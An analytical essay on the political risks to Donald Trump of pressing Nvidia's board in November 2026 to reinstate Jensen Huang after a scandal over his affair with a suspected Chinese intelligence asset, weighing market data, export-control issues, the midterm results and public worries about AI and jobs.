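# The political cost to Donald Trump of backing Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

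## The Nvidia scandal and Trump's position after the midterms

On 23 November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for artificial intelligence (AI) chips, voted unanimously to restore Jensen Huang as president, chief executive and director. Huang had resigned eleven days earlier over an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Less than a week before the vote, the board had said publicly that it did not intend to bring him back. President Donald Trump pressed the directors to change course and took credit when they did. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes him telling the broadcaster CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important." *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that investors and employees also pressured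 the board.

Political analysts spent the following days working out what political cost this might have for Trump. A political cost is a loss of voters, allies, room to act or protection from investigation that results from something a politician did. By late November Trump was already short of several of these for reasons unrelated to Nvidia, and those losses have to be counted separately.

### What Nvidia sells, and to whom it may not

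AI companies use Nvidia's chips to train their models and run them for customers. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, a little over twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Newsweek's Hanson writes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that Nvidia's growth has relied on financing it provides to its own customers. A bad month for Nvidia can therefore hurt firms that depend on it for funding as well as hardware.

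Nvidia's troubles can also hurt anyone who owns shares, because the company was worth about $4.5 trillion in early November and weighs heavily in the stock indices that pension and savings funds follow. *Meet the New Boss, Same as the Old Boss* (2026), a commentary on the election-tracking site Electoral-vote, compares Huang with J.P. Morgan, the financier whom Theodore Roosevelt's administration asked to prop up the banks in 1907, when the country had no central bank. It argues that the US economy again depends on one man, "or, at least, that's what Donald Trump thinks." That qualification is fair, because Morgan put up cash, while Huang brought investors' confidence and 33 years of running the company. Eleven days without him were far too few to find out whether the chips would sell as well under somebody else.

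The chips are also a national security matter. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China and some other buyers to keep the most capable AI hardware from a rival state, but the government can license particular sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its older Hopper line to China in the August-to-October quarter. Colette Kress, its finance chief, later told investors that those shipments had stopped.

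The export rules handle resale badly. A company in Southeast Asia may be able to buy chips that a company in Shanghai cannot, and officials then have to find out where the chips went and who is using them. Passing restricted chips to a forbidden buyer is known as diversion. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert American AI technology to China, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro left its board after being indicted on Nvidia smuggling charges.

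A June 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee contrasted such cases with Huang's public statements that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero." The letter also cited Culper Research, which alleges that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, partly through illegal diversion. Culper is a short seller, so it profits when a share price falls, and its figure deserves some suspicion. The indictments are better evidence that diversion is a real problem, though they are not convictions and do not show that Nvidia knew about it.

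### Alice Huang and Megaspeed

The scandal centers on Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that bought about $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Alice Huang* (Shum, 2026). In late 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. It later handed the case to the Justice Department, which is conducting a criminal investigation.

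Megaspeed denies breaking the rules. In December 2025 it said that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out inspections or reviews over six months and found "no evidence" of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said that investigators "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims, but that is hard to reconcile with a criminal inquiry that is still open. The authorities in Singapore are pursuing a separate case against Megaspeed over suspected corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

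Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and a former senior executive at Megaspeed. She is not related to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed says she has had no role there since August 2025, while Singapore says she downplayed her role (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that surveillance of her in the chip case had revealed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. Some officials suspected her of working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

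None of the evidence behind that suspicion is public. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over ties to China. The Chinese government called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Even if US intelligence is right about her, that would not prove that Jensen Huang helped. Hanson notes that no public evidence has established that he knowingly assisted Chinese intelligence.

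Shum, a businessman with more than two decades of experience in China, doubts the spy story. He suspects that Alice Huang is mainly a commercial fixer, perhaps what Chinese speakers call a "white glove," a person who fronts for somebody else's business interests. He infers this from corporate records of her earlier career, which show a series of deals with layered ownership that could separate the names on the documents from the people with money at stake. Shum has no more access to the intelligence than any other outsider. His theory would also do little to help Megaspeed, because a front for hidden buyers is roughly what an investigator of chip diversion would be looking for.

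### Huang's access to the president

Before the scandal became public, few executives could match Huang's standing in Washington. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Huang's Coziness with Trump Wasn't Enough to Save Him* (2026), described nearly two years of direct access to Trump and "vast influence over America's AI policy." Some administration officials were deeply uncomfortable with his posture toward China from the start, but the Journal reported that their concerns "fell on deaf ears."

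How much Trump knew, and when, directly affects the political damage he might face later. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026) relays a Newsweek report that Trump was briefed on the intelligence findings about a year before the scandal broke and took no action. This account is second-hand and should carry limited weight. But the New York Times also reported that Trump kept backing Huang after the agencies had concluded that Huang was having an affair with a suspected spy. If both reports are right, Trump cannot easily claim that the scandal surprised him.

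### From the first report to the board's refusal

Huang kept his job for two weeks after the Times story of 29 October. On Sunday 8 November he wrote to Nvidia's staff in *A Message to Our Company*, "I was unfaithful to my wife." The board opened an independent investigation the same day, citing reports that he had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort." It said it had confidence in him and no reason to think anyone had compromised national or company security. Trump called Huang "an honorable guy."

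On Tuesday 10 November the board's independent members announced that they had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, to run the inquiry. Trump called Huang the same day and urged him to keep fighting for his job. Political Wire's *Trump Had Urged Nvidia's Jensen Huang to Fight* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which described the call as "the latest instance of Mr. Trump defending and protecting Mr. Huang."

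Huang resigned despite the call, after the Times reported on Wednesday that he had had another affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The board could judge a relationship with a subordinate under its own code of conduct, whereas nobody outside government could inspect the evidence for the spying allegation. The directors accepted his resignation that day, and Nvidia announced it on the morning of Thursday 12 November. Kress became interim chief executive while keeping her finance job, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the first chair in the board's history.

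Nvidia's shares fell 10% before the market opened after Huang resigned, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) cites estimates of 12% and 14% for the drop at the open, but the loss had narrowed to about 4% by midday. The shares later fell much further. On 23 November they opened at $165.57, up 33%, so they had closed the previous Friday at around $124. That close was down nearly half from October's record of $239.24, and perhaps 30% since Huang's departure. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had lost all its gains for 2026.

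That was only partly about Huang. Nvidia's shares were already well below their October peak before he resigned, general distrust of AI was weighing on the sector, and the stock market debut of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, did not lift other shares that week. Still, the size of the jump on the morning of his return suggests that investors valued his leadership very highly.

Within a week, Trump urged Huang to fight, named a successor, and then came back to supporting Huang. On the day of the resignation he wrote on social media that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace him. Huang's supporters were gathering signatures on a "Stand with Jensen" petition, which Elon Musk said he had signed, and one ally told the Financial Times that they wanted the White House on their side. On Sunday 15 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called for a wholesale cleaning at Nvidia. Trump contradicted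 him the next day, saying that Huang had "learned a big lesson" and that he "would certainly not mind" seeing him reinstated. Because Trump had wavered and then gone against his Treasury secretary's public advice, what he did next looks more like a choice than steady loyalty to a friend, which makes it easier to hold against him.

On Tuesday 17 November, Huang posted an offer to return if the board decided that it was in the best interest of the company and the country. Nvidia rejected the offer the same day, at the start of its quarterly call with analysts. *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026) quotes Jones saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO." Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Trump, by then in Manila, called the committee "a great idea."

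The refusal did not look reckless at the time. Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter and raised its outlook for the next fiscal year, and its shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading. Huang was still in charge when the reported quarter ended, so its results are little evidence of how Nvidia would perform without him, but Kress would have to defend the forecasts. Two days earlier, Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst and one of the company's best-known admirers, had told Newsweek that he saw "no chance" of a comeback. The refusal stood through Thursday 19 November, and Trump began trying to overturn it the next day.

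### A president who had just lost Congress

The scandal broke five days before the midterm elections of 3 November, and Huang's admission came five days after them, so the reinstatement was not what voters were punishing.

Voters punished Trump's party in the midterms. Electoral-vote's count on 24 November gave the Democrats 56 seats in the next Senate and the Republicans 44. The Republican losses included Alaska, where Mary Peltola beat the incumbent, Dan Sullivan. Hanson described the Democrats as poised to take control of both houses of Congress. Until the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, the old Congress continues as a lame duck, the name for an officeholder or legislature whose power people expect to shrink because its term will soon end.

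A Senate majority of 56 can appoint committee chairs, who can call hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. It is too small to override a president's veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. The election therefore threatened Trump's protection from investigation more than his ability to block laws, and it did so before he had done anything to help Huang.

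Trump is also a lame duck, since the Constitution bars him from a third term. *Meet the New Boss, Same as the Old Boss* argues that this frees him because he can no longer prevent Democratic investigations by winning an election, has never cared much about his party's future without him, and cares instead about a legacy that he ties to the stock market. The argument has some merit, but it addresses how much political damage would bother Trump, not how large the damage would be. Republicans who face voters in 2028 may lose support over Nvidia whether or not he minds, and they may become less willing to do what he asks.

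Analysts' forecasts from late November also need to be distinguished from the evidence available by 6 December, less than two weeks after the reinstatement. A prediction that voters will come to link Trump with AI billionaires, or that his vice president will suffer for it in 2028, may be correct even if there was no evidence for it by then. Lawmakers' statements, opinion polls and movements in Nvidia's share price could all appear within that time, although a poll can show that people dislike Trump without showing whether Nvidia is the reason. Democratic investigations are even harder to attribute to Trump's support for Huang, because the party had the votes to open them in January whatever he did. They count as political damage from backing Huang only to the extent that they go further, or win more Republican help, than they would have if Trump had stayed out of it. Huang's appointments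 with congressional committees, which he had accepted before the reinstatement, began on 1 December. The first subpoena from a Democratic chair could not come before January.

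## How Trump won Huang's reinstatement, and his economic case for it

Friday 20 November ended a very bad week for American shares. Nvidia lost 14% that day, its sixth fall in a row, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, lost 3.7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Three other chipmakers, AMD, Micron and Broadcom, each fell by more than 10%. Trump first intervened that same day at a press conference, then continued in private over the weekend.

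The cause of Friday's drop in Nvidia's shares doesn't fit well with the story Trump told afterwards. Investors had been selling the stock since Huang left, but Friday's drop followed reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was examining the company's accounting. Huang's return might reassure people who had sold because he was gone, but it could not settle a question about the accounts, and any problem in them would date mostly from his own years in charge.

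### A weekend of pressure on the directors

Much of what is public about the weekend comes from the New York Times. According to Slashdot's *Trump Is Said to Have Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's report, Trump directed the effort himself and assigned Vice President JD Vance to get federal officials to confirm that Huang was not facing criminal charges and that they did not consider him a national security risk. The Russian news site Life.ru, also citing the Times, adds in *NYT* (2026) that, at Trump's request, Vance talked privately with Huang about his return.

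Other accounts fit this one. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of strategizing by administration officials, who said Trump was motivated by worries about the economy. Stanciuc (2026), in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*, calls the operation a "war room". Politico reported that Vance pushed for Huang's return after concluding that the evidence of lawbreaking was too thin. The News International's *JD Vance played key role in Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's reinstatement* (2026) relays that report and attributes the claim about Vance's role to White House allies, who had good reason to spread the credit on a day when Nvidia's shares were soaring.

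The directors who had refused Huang on Tuesday had good reason to want both assurances before they took him back on Sunday. They could see the share price and the petition, but they couldn't read intelligence files or know whether prosecutors were preparing a case. If they had reinstated Huang and the Justice Department had then charged him in January, angry shareholders might well have sued them. Only the government could tell the board how big that risk was.

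According to Huamani and Madhani, Trump said that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, had given him the assurance about criminal charges, telling him that investigators had nothing showing Huang had broken the law. That describes the evidence the government held in late November. It does not rule out later charges, and the criminal inquiry into Megaspeed was still open.

No one has named an official who gave the security assurance. Trump told CNBC that the board had asked for one and that "we gave him assurance at least with everything we know" (Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them*). The words "at least" leave some room for damaging information to emerge later, and lawmakers soon asked how sound the assurance was.

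On Sunday 22 November Trump spoke to Huang, who promised to work harder than before his fall. That night Trump urged Nvidia on Truth Social, his social network, to take Huang back. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) quotes the post, in which Trump argued that Huang's return would be good for Nvidia and for the country. The directors voted the same evening. They had spent the weekend hearing from the administration, so they probably learned nothing new from the post, but it publicly tied Trump to the decision before anyone outside knew of it.

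Trump nearly gave the news away moments before the announcement on Monday morning, when he told Liz Landers of PBS that Huang was "back where he should be." When she asked what he meant, he said Huang would be back soon, "hopefully."

Nvidia acknowledged in its announcement, as companies seldom do, that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore "confident that Mr. Huang's reinstatement poses no national security risk." Mollman points out in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia did not identify the officials or explain what information they had relied on.

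The directors kept some of the arrangements they had made in Huang's absence. Harvey Jones stayed on as chair, and the company kept looking for a chief compliance officer. The independent inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang also continued, and he agreed to cooperate. The board therefore accepted the government's account of that danger before its own investigators had finished examining it.

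### Whether Trump phoned the board

Trump claimed credit for Huang's reinstatement. "I convinced them. I made the deal," he told CNBC, as quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*. It is less clear exactly what he did to convince them.

The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported on Monday that Trump had dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, responded that Trump had been "totally involved," which neither confirms nor denies a phone call. Trump declined to say whether he had called in. "Basically, I was represented at the board," he said.

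A different version came out on 1 December, when Huang answered questions from House committees behind closed doors. That evening, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said Huang had told lawmakers that Vice President Vance urged the board to reinstate him (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). *Jensen Huang Reveals That Vance, Not Trump, Made Call to Nvidia Board* (Yee, 2026) presents Khanna's account as contradicting the earlier story, with Vance rather than Trump making the call.

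Both versions are weakly sourced. Semafor had a single anonymous source. Khanna was repeating Huang, who was not a director that weekend and so may have heard it secondhand. Khanna is also a Democrat, and his party would be glad to tie the scandal to a possible Republican candidate for president in 2028. Both men may have phoned. Trump's remark about being represented fits a call from Vance, while another line from the CNBC interview, "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," fits a call from Trump.

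The answer hardly affects Trump's political standing, because he said on television that the deal was his, but it matters much more for Vance.

### The case for bringing Huang back

Trump defends the intervention with one argument about money and another about China. The first starts from the size of Nvidia's losses. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the financial company Nationwide, told Kiplinger that Nvidia had lost $2.7 trillion in market value over six weeks. Savers felt the loss through their retirement funds. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reports that, on the morning of the reinstatement, a 1% move in Nvidia affected the S&P 500 more than a 1% move in all but two companies in the index.

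If investors were selling because they had lost faith in the leadership of the AI industry's main supplier, and Trump could restore that faith by talking to a few directors, he would have struggled to explain to someone about to retire why he had done nothing. The intervention cost taxpayers nothing and required no new law. The directors remained legally free to refuse, as they had five days earlier.

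Trump put more weight on the second part. When a reporter asked whether the share slide had influenced him, he replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term," according to Gioino's *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Chips go out of date quickly, so the United States keeps a lead over China only as long as its next design is better. Trump told CNBC that President Xi Jinping of China had called Huang the most brilliant person in the business. He said the United States has "to protect our geniuses," according to the transcript in ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Raw Story's *'Big takeaways': Trump's eye-opening Nvidia admissions unpacked on CNN* (2026) reports that he also suggested any contact Huang had had with China mattered less than keeping his "brainpower"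 in the United States.

Trump could have taken that argument further. Huang still knew Nvidia's plans after he resigned. If a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, he might have been more vulnerable humiliated, out of work and without a compliance department than as a closely watched chief executive. Nobody had shown publicly that he had broken any law. A government that had investigated him and found no evidence of a crime could reasonably say so rather than let suspicion end his career.

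Investors welcomed Huang's return. Nvidia's shares closed 31.5% higher on Monday 23 November, their biggest daily gain since May 2003, as The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports. The company regained $954 billion in market value, a one-day record for any US company. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out access to them, rose 22.3%. The S&P 500 gained 4.7%, its best day since April 2025, when Trump paused most of the tariffs that were sinking the market. American stocks recovered just over half of what they had lost the week before.

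Some of that rebound was probably coming anyway. Before Nvidia announced anything, trading in futures, contracts that let investors bet on future prices, already pointed to an end to the S&P 500's seven-day losing streak. Huang's resignation also can't explain the whole $2.7 trillion, since roughly half of the fall in the share price came before it. Hackett doubted that the company's real worth had changed much. "These are trillions of dollars moving on emotion, not fundamentals," he said. If he is right, Nvidia might have recovered in time without Huang. Trump could fairly answer that companies that rely on Nvidia for financing may not have been able to wait.

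The board might have taken Huang back without help from Washington. Current and former employees, investors and other Silicon Valley figures had signed the petition for him. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, without a president's intervention. Huamani and Madhani recall that he returned within days of his ouster, after employees revolted.

Nvidia's directors, though, had resisted the petition on 17 November. Between then and the vote, the shares kept falling, bringing the week's loss to nearly 23%, and the administration supplied its assurances. Most likely, the falling price made the directors want Huang back and the assurances made it safe for them to act. If so, Trump helped, but less than he claims. That should limit his share of the blame if things go wrong, but he has undermined this defense by telling everyone that he made the deal.

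### How much of the economy was at stake

On the day of the reinstatement, Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership to ensure the "Success and Prosperity" of both Nvidia and the American economy. He went further on 3 December, while senators were questioning Huang. "I don't want to be presiding over a Financial Collapse," he wrote, vowing not to end up like Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Great Depression began (quoted in Spiering, *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*, 2026).

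A rough calculation helps to check this claim. Economists commonly estimate that people spend a few cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At three cents, the $2.7 trillion that Nvidia lost over six weeks would reduce spending by about $80 billion a year if the shares never recovered. Other shares fell too, so the full effect would be larger.

The US economy is a little over $30 trillion, so $80 billion is about a quarter of 1% of it. Losing several times that would hurt, especially with hiring already so weak that the country lost 6,000 jobs in November. But the damage would be far smaller than in the first years of the Depression, when US output fell by roughly a quarter.

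The damage could exceed this sum, which includes only the spending that shareholders would cut. Lenders who had financed data centers might also take losses and then refuse credit to businesses outside AI. A president could reasonably worry about that.

Trump has a good case that Huang's return would lift share prices, but little support for his claim that it prevented a depression. The weaker part of that argument is how much depended on Huang himself. A depression would require AI investment to stop or nearly stop, and his absence endangered only whatever part of that investment depended on him running Nvidia. The company had just issued a confident forecast without him. Barclays analysts quoted by the Associated Press on the day of the rally expected the industry's troubles to slow the build-out without derailing it.

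### Owning what happens next

By claiming credit for the reinstatement, Trump took on a share of the risk from bad news about Nvidia, which had mainly been a problem for Huang, the board and the shareholders. Wright (2026) made this argument in *Trump's Bet on Jensen Huang and Nvidia Carries Political Risks*, published the day after the reinstatement in National Review, the conservative magazine where he is executive editor. He accepts that the episode demonstrated the White House's raw power, but doubts that using it was wise. He argues that Trump has "irrevocably associated himself" with Huang, Nvidia's performance, "perhaps even something as unforgiving as Nvidia's stock price," and anything that may yet come out about what Huang knew.

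Trump has more to lose than to gain politically from backing Huang's return. He will struggle to get much credit for preventing a crash, because people can't see one that didn't happen, but they can easily see a fall in Nvidia's share price. He also owned Nvidia shares, which makes it easier for opponents to doubt that he acted for the country.

*D.C. Insider Reveals Why Trump's 'Biggest Gamble' May Not Pay Off* (Latchem, 2026) reports that Edward Luce, a columnist at the Financial Times, suggested a week later that backing Huang may be Trump's "biggest gamble." Wright worries about what Nvidia could do to Trump, but Luce is equally concerned about the president's effect on the company. He calls Trump Huang's "de facto boss" and Nvidia the AI sector's "central bank," so a great deal of investment now depends on the whims of a politician in trouble. This also leaves Trump politically exposed.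 If the administration next lets Nvidia sell more chips to China, critics can say that Trump is doing a favor for his own man, even if officials have good reasons.

"De facto boss" is too strong, because the directors, not Trump, can dismiss Huang, and their inquiry may still give them grounds. But they changed their minds in five days, and defying the president by removing Huang again would take some courage. Luce also thinks the affair has made it harder for Republicans to defend Trump and has exposed a rivalry between Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who opposed Huang's return.

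Charlie Spiering, writing in The American Conservative on 4 December, traces the story back to 31 January 2025, when Trump first met Huang. Cheap and capable Chinese models had just shaken the American AI industry. Huang and the investor David Sacks were among the first technology leaders to offer Trump a plan for competing with China, which was to remove whatever was slowing American companies down. Trump liked the plan and, according to Spiering, went on to stake much of his economic legacy on AI. He now wants credit for preventing the next Great Depression with a "personal bailout" of Huang.

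This history somewhat weakens Wright's warning. If Trump had already staked his legacy on AI, a collapse in AI shares would have hurt him even if he had never contacted Nvidia's board, and he might have been accused of doing nothing to stop it. Seen that way, he was trying to rescue a bet he had made almost two years before. The extra risk he took on in November is narrower than "Nvidia's performance" and covers only troubles specific to Nvidia and Huang, for which voters would otherwise have had no reason to hold a president responsible.

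### Whether the rally lasted

Falling shares in a single company are unlikely to lose a president many votes on their own, because voters have their own jobs and bills to judge him by. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment rose from 48 in October to 51.5 in November, while people's expectations of inflation over the next year fell from 4.7% to 3.7%. Sentiment improved even though Nvidia's shares had been falling for more than a month by 20 November, when the university published those figures. Its interviewers cannot, however, have caught the full effect of that week's selling.

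Trump could suffer wider political damage if Nvidia's shares pulled down the whole market, and with it people's retirement savings. That had not happened by Friday 4 December.

| Closing level | 20 November | 23 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia share price | about $124 | about $164 | about $139 |
| S&P 500 | 6,910 | 7,237 | 7,297 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 22,618 | 24,090 | 24,187 |
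| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 48,147 | 49,595 | 50,761 |

The last Nvidia price is an estimate. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), gave a price of $136.81 during trading on 4 December, when the shares were down 9.14%. They finished the day down 7.81%. By that estimate, Nvidia had lost nearly two-thirds of its gain from the day Huang returned but was still about 11% above its price before the weekend of the intervention. All three indices closed that day slightly above their 23 November levels.

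Savers who hold index funds had kept the gains of the rally, so they had no new reason to be angry with Trump. But the wider market had kept those gains while Nvidia was falling again under Huang. That is a little embarrassing for Trump, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depended on Huang.

The slide was uneven. On 1 December, the day of Huang's closed-door session with House committees, Nvidia rose 2.7%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) describes AI shares as still recovering. Sentiment worsened on Friday, the day after Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* adds that companies can ask for five more days, and that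 Kress had indicated only days before that Nvidia would file on time. José Torres, an economist at Interactive Brokers, partly blamed Huang's testimony, which in his view suggested that Nvidia had been far too lax about diversion and raised fears of tougher export controls.

Investors had another reason to sell on Friday. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Slower growth at one of the biggest users of AI hardware is bad for everyone who makes it. Nvidia fell 7.81%, AMD 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Because its rivals fell about as much, Nvidia's loss is poor evidence that investors were punishing Huang, though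 news about Nvidia may have pulled the other two down.

The share price is therefore the weakest of the ties that Wright describes, because Trump can nearly always point to something else that moved it. He would have no such excuse if investigators found that Huang had known more than he admitted. Trump told CNBC that a "very thorough investigation" had shown that Huang "did nothing wrong" beyond some bad judgment. If the board's inquiry or the Justice Department found otherwise, his statement would look careless or worse.

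Nvidia's accounts pose a similar risk for Trump. The administration's assurances covered crime and national security, and there is no sign that anyone reassured the board about the SEC's questions. If the late quarterly report turns out to reflect a serious accounting problem, Trump will have pressed for the return of the man who was in charge when it arose. He still supported Huang on 4 December, when Nvidia's shares were falling again, saying that he "personally" would not want to lose him.

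## AI wealth, job fears and what voters think

Trump could lose voters over the reinstatement even if Nvidia thrives. If many Americans believe AI is making a few people very rich at everyone else's expense, a president who rescues one of those people has taken the unpopular side, and a rising share price makes it worse. The Wall Street Journal made roughly this argument in a news analysis on 27 November, separate from its editorial on the affair.

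Political Wire's *The High Political Cost of Trump's Loyalty to Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes the Journal's argument that Trump has staked much of his second-term legacy on the idea that "what is good for artificial-intelligence companies is good for America." His push for Huang was one of several actions that allied him with AI leaders who are amassing enormous wealth. Those leaders face a backlash from voters, who worry about their job prospects and think politicians give special deals to themselves and to insiders. The Journal concludes that this skepticism is compounding Trump's other political problems as Congress prepares to investigate his administration's dealings with Nvidia.

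Only the last step of the Journal's argument is about political cost, and the other steps could all be true even if that one is false. Plenty of people dislike both AI billionaires and Trump, but the Journal's conclusion holds only if disliking AI billionaires turns people against Trump who did not already disapprove of him. About six in ten Americans disapproved of him before he did anything for Huang, so there were fewer such people left than a year earlier.

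### Trump's record with the AI industry

The first step is the easiest to accept, and Spiering reads Trump's economic legacy the same way. It is much less certain that Trump can persuade the public that the bet is good for them. The Journal's wording recalls an older case that helps explain why.

In 1953 Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, told senators considering him for defense secretary that he had always thought what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and vice versa. The remark had some basis, though people have mocked it ever since. General Motors employed around half a million people, so a good year for the company benefited many households through their wages. Nvidia employs tens of thousands of people worldwide and has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Americans who gain from its success are mostly shareholders, and the richest tenth of households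 own the great majority of shares.

Trump has repeatedly supported the AI industry since returning to office. On the day he took office in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety. The next day, he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House while they announced Stargate, a data center venture that they said would spend up to $500 billion. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China and signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

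Some of Trump's decisions went against the companies' interests. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, to China, and Nvidia warned that this could cost it $5.5 billion. Trump changed his mind that summer. When he allowed the H200 sales, he demanded a quarter of the revenue for the government.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations in a probe that began that summer. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the probe could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

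The FTC's probe is evidence against the claim that Trump's government does whatever the AI industry wants. It is weaker evidence against the Journal's argument that Trump has allied himself with the industry's leaders, because a government can be friendly to chipmakers and data center builders while its consumer agency looks into chatbots. Hardly any voters follow subpoenas, and more of them probably noticed Trump saying on television that he had got Huang his job back.

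The reinstatement also differs from the earlier acts in helping one person, which probably makes it more damaging. Trump could defend Stargate or the order on state laws as a policy for the whole country, even if it helped particular companies. In November he helped a billionaire who had lost his job after an affair with a subordinate. Voters can see, without any view on AI policy, that an ordinary manager in the same position couldn't expect the vice president to spend a weekend collecting assurances on his behalf.

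### Fears about jobs, and the jobs themselves

Americans were worried about AI and work long before the scandal. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The poll is more than a year old, and it measured concern about the country's workers, not whether people expected to lose their own jobs. Still, it gives little sign that the public is eager to see the AI industry's leaders rewarded.

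Labor market data gives these worries some support, though less than their strength might suggest. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios called these "missing jobs". White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations identified AI as a possible cause.

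AI is only a possible cause of the shortfall, because a gap between actual employment and an old trend reflects everything that has changed since the trend was drawn. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so some of the shortfall would probably exist even without chatbots.

Companies themselves blame AI for fewer layoffs. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly a third of 1% of the more than one and a half million layoffs and discharges American employers make in a typical month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some will blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting that sales are weak, and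 others won't mention AI even when it was the reason.

Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend. Trump could cite that number, since it is larger than the number of announced AI layoffs. But the two numbers measure different things, and extra work for an electrician in Texas is no comfort to a marketing assistant in Chicago who has lost her job. Much of the construction work will also end when the buildings are finished.

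Burning Glass and RAISE US found that the missing jobs come from people never being hired, not from layoffs, and this is their most important finding for politics. People who are fired usually hear a reason, but those who send out many applications and get no replies have to guess, and by late 2026 AI was an obvious guess. Parents of graduates can make the same guess. Fear of AI could therefore spread well beyond the people it has put out of work, even with unemployment at 4.0% in November.

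White House spokesman Davis Ingle credited the administration with more than a million new private-sector jobs, in a statement that Stevenson (2026) quotes in *Trump's approval rating keeps falling after midterm losses*. Even if that is true, it may not reassure people who worry about the next five years.

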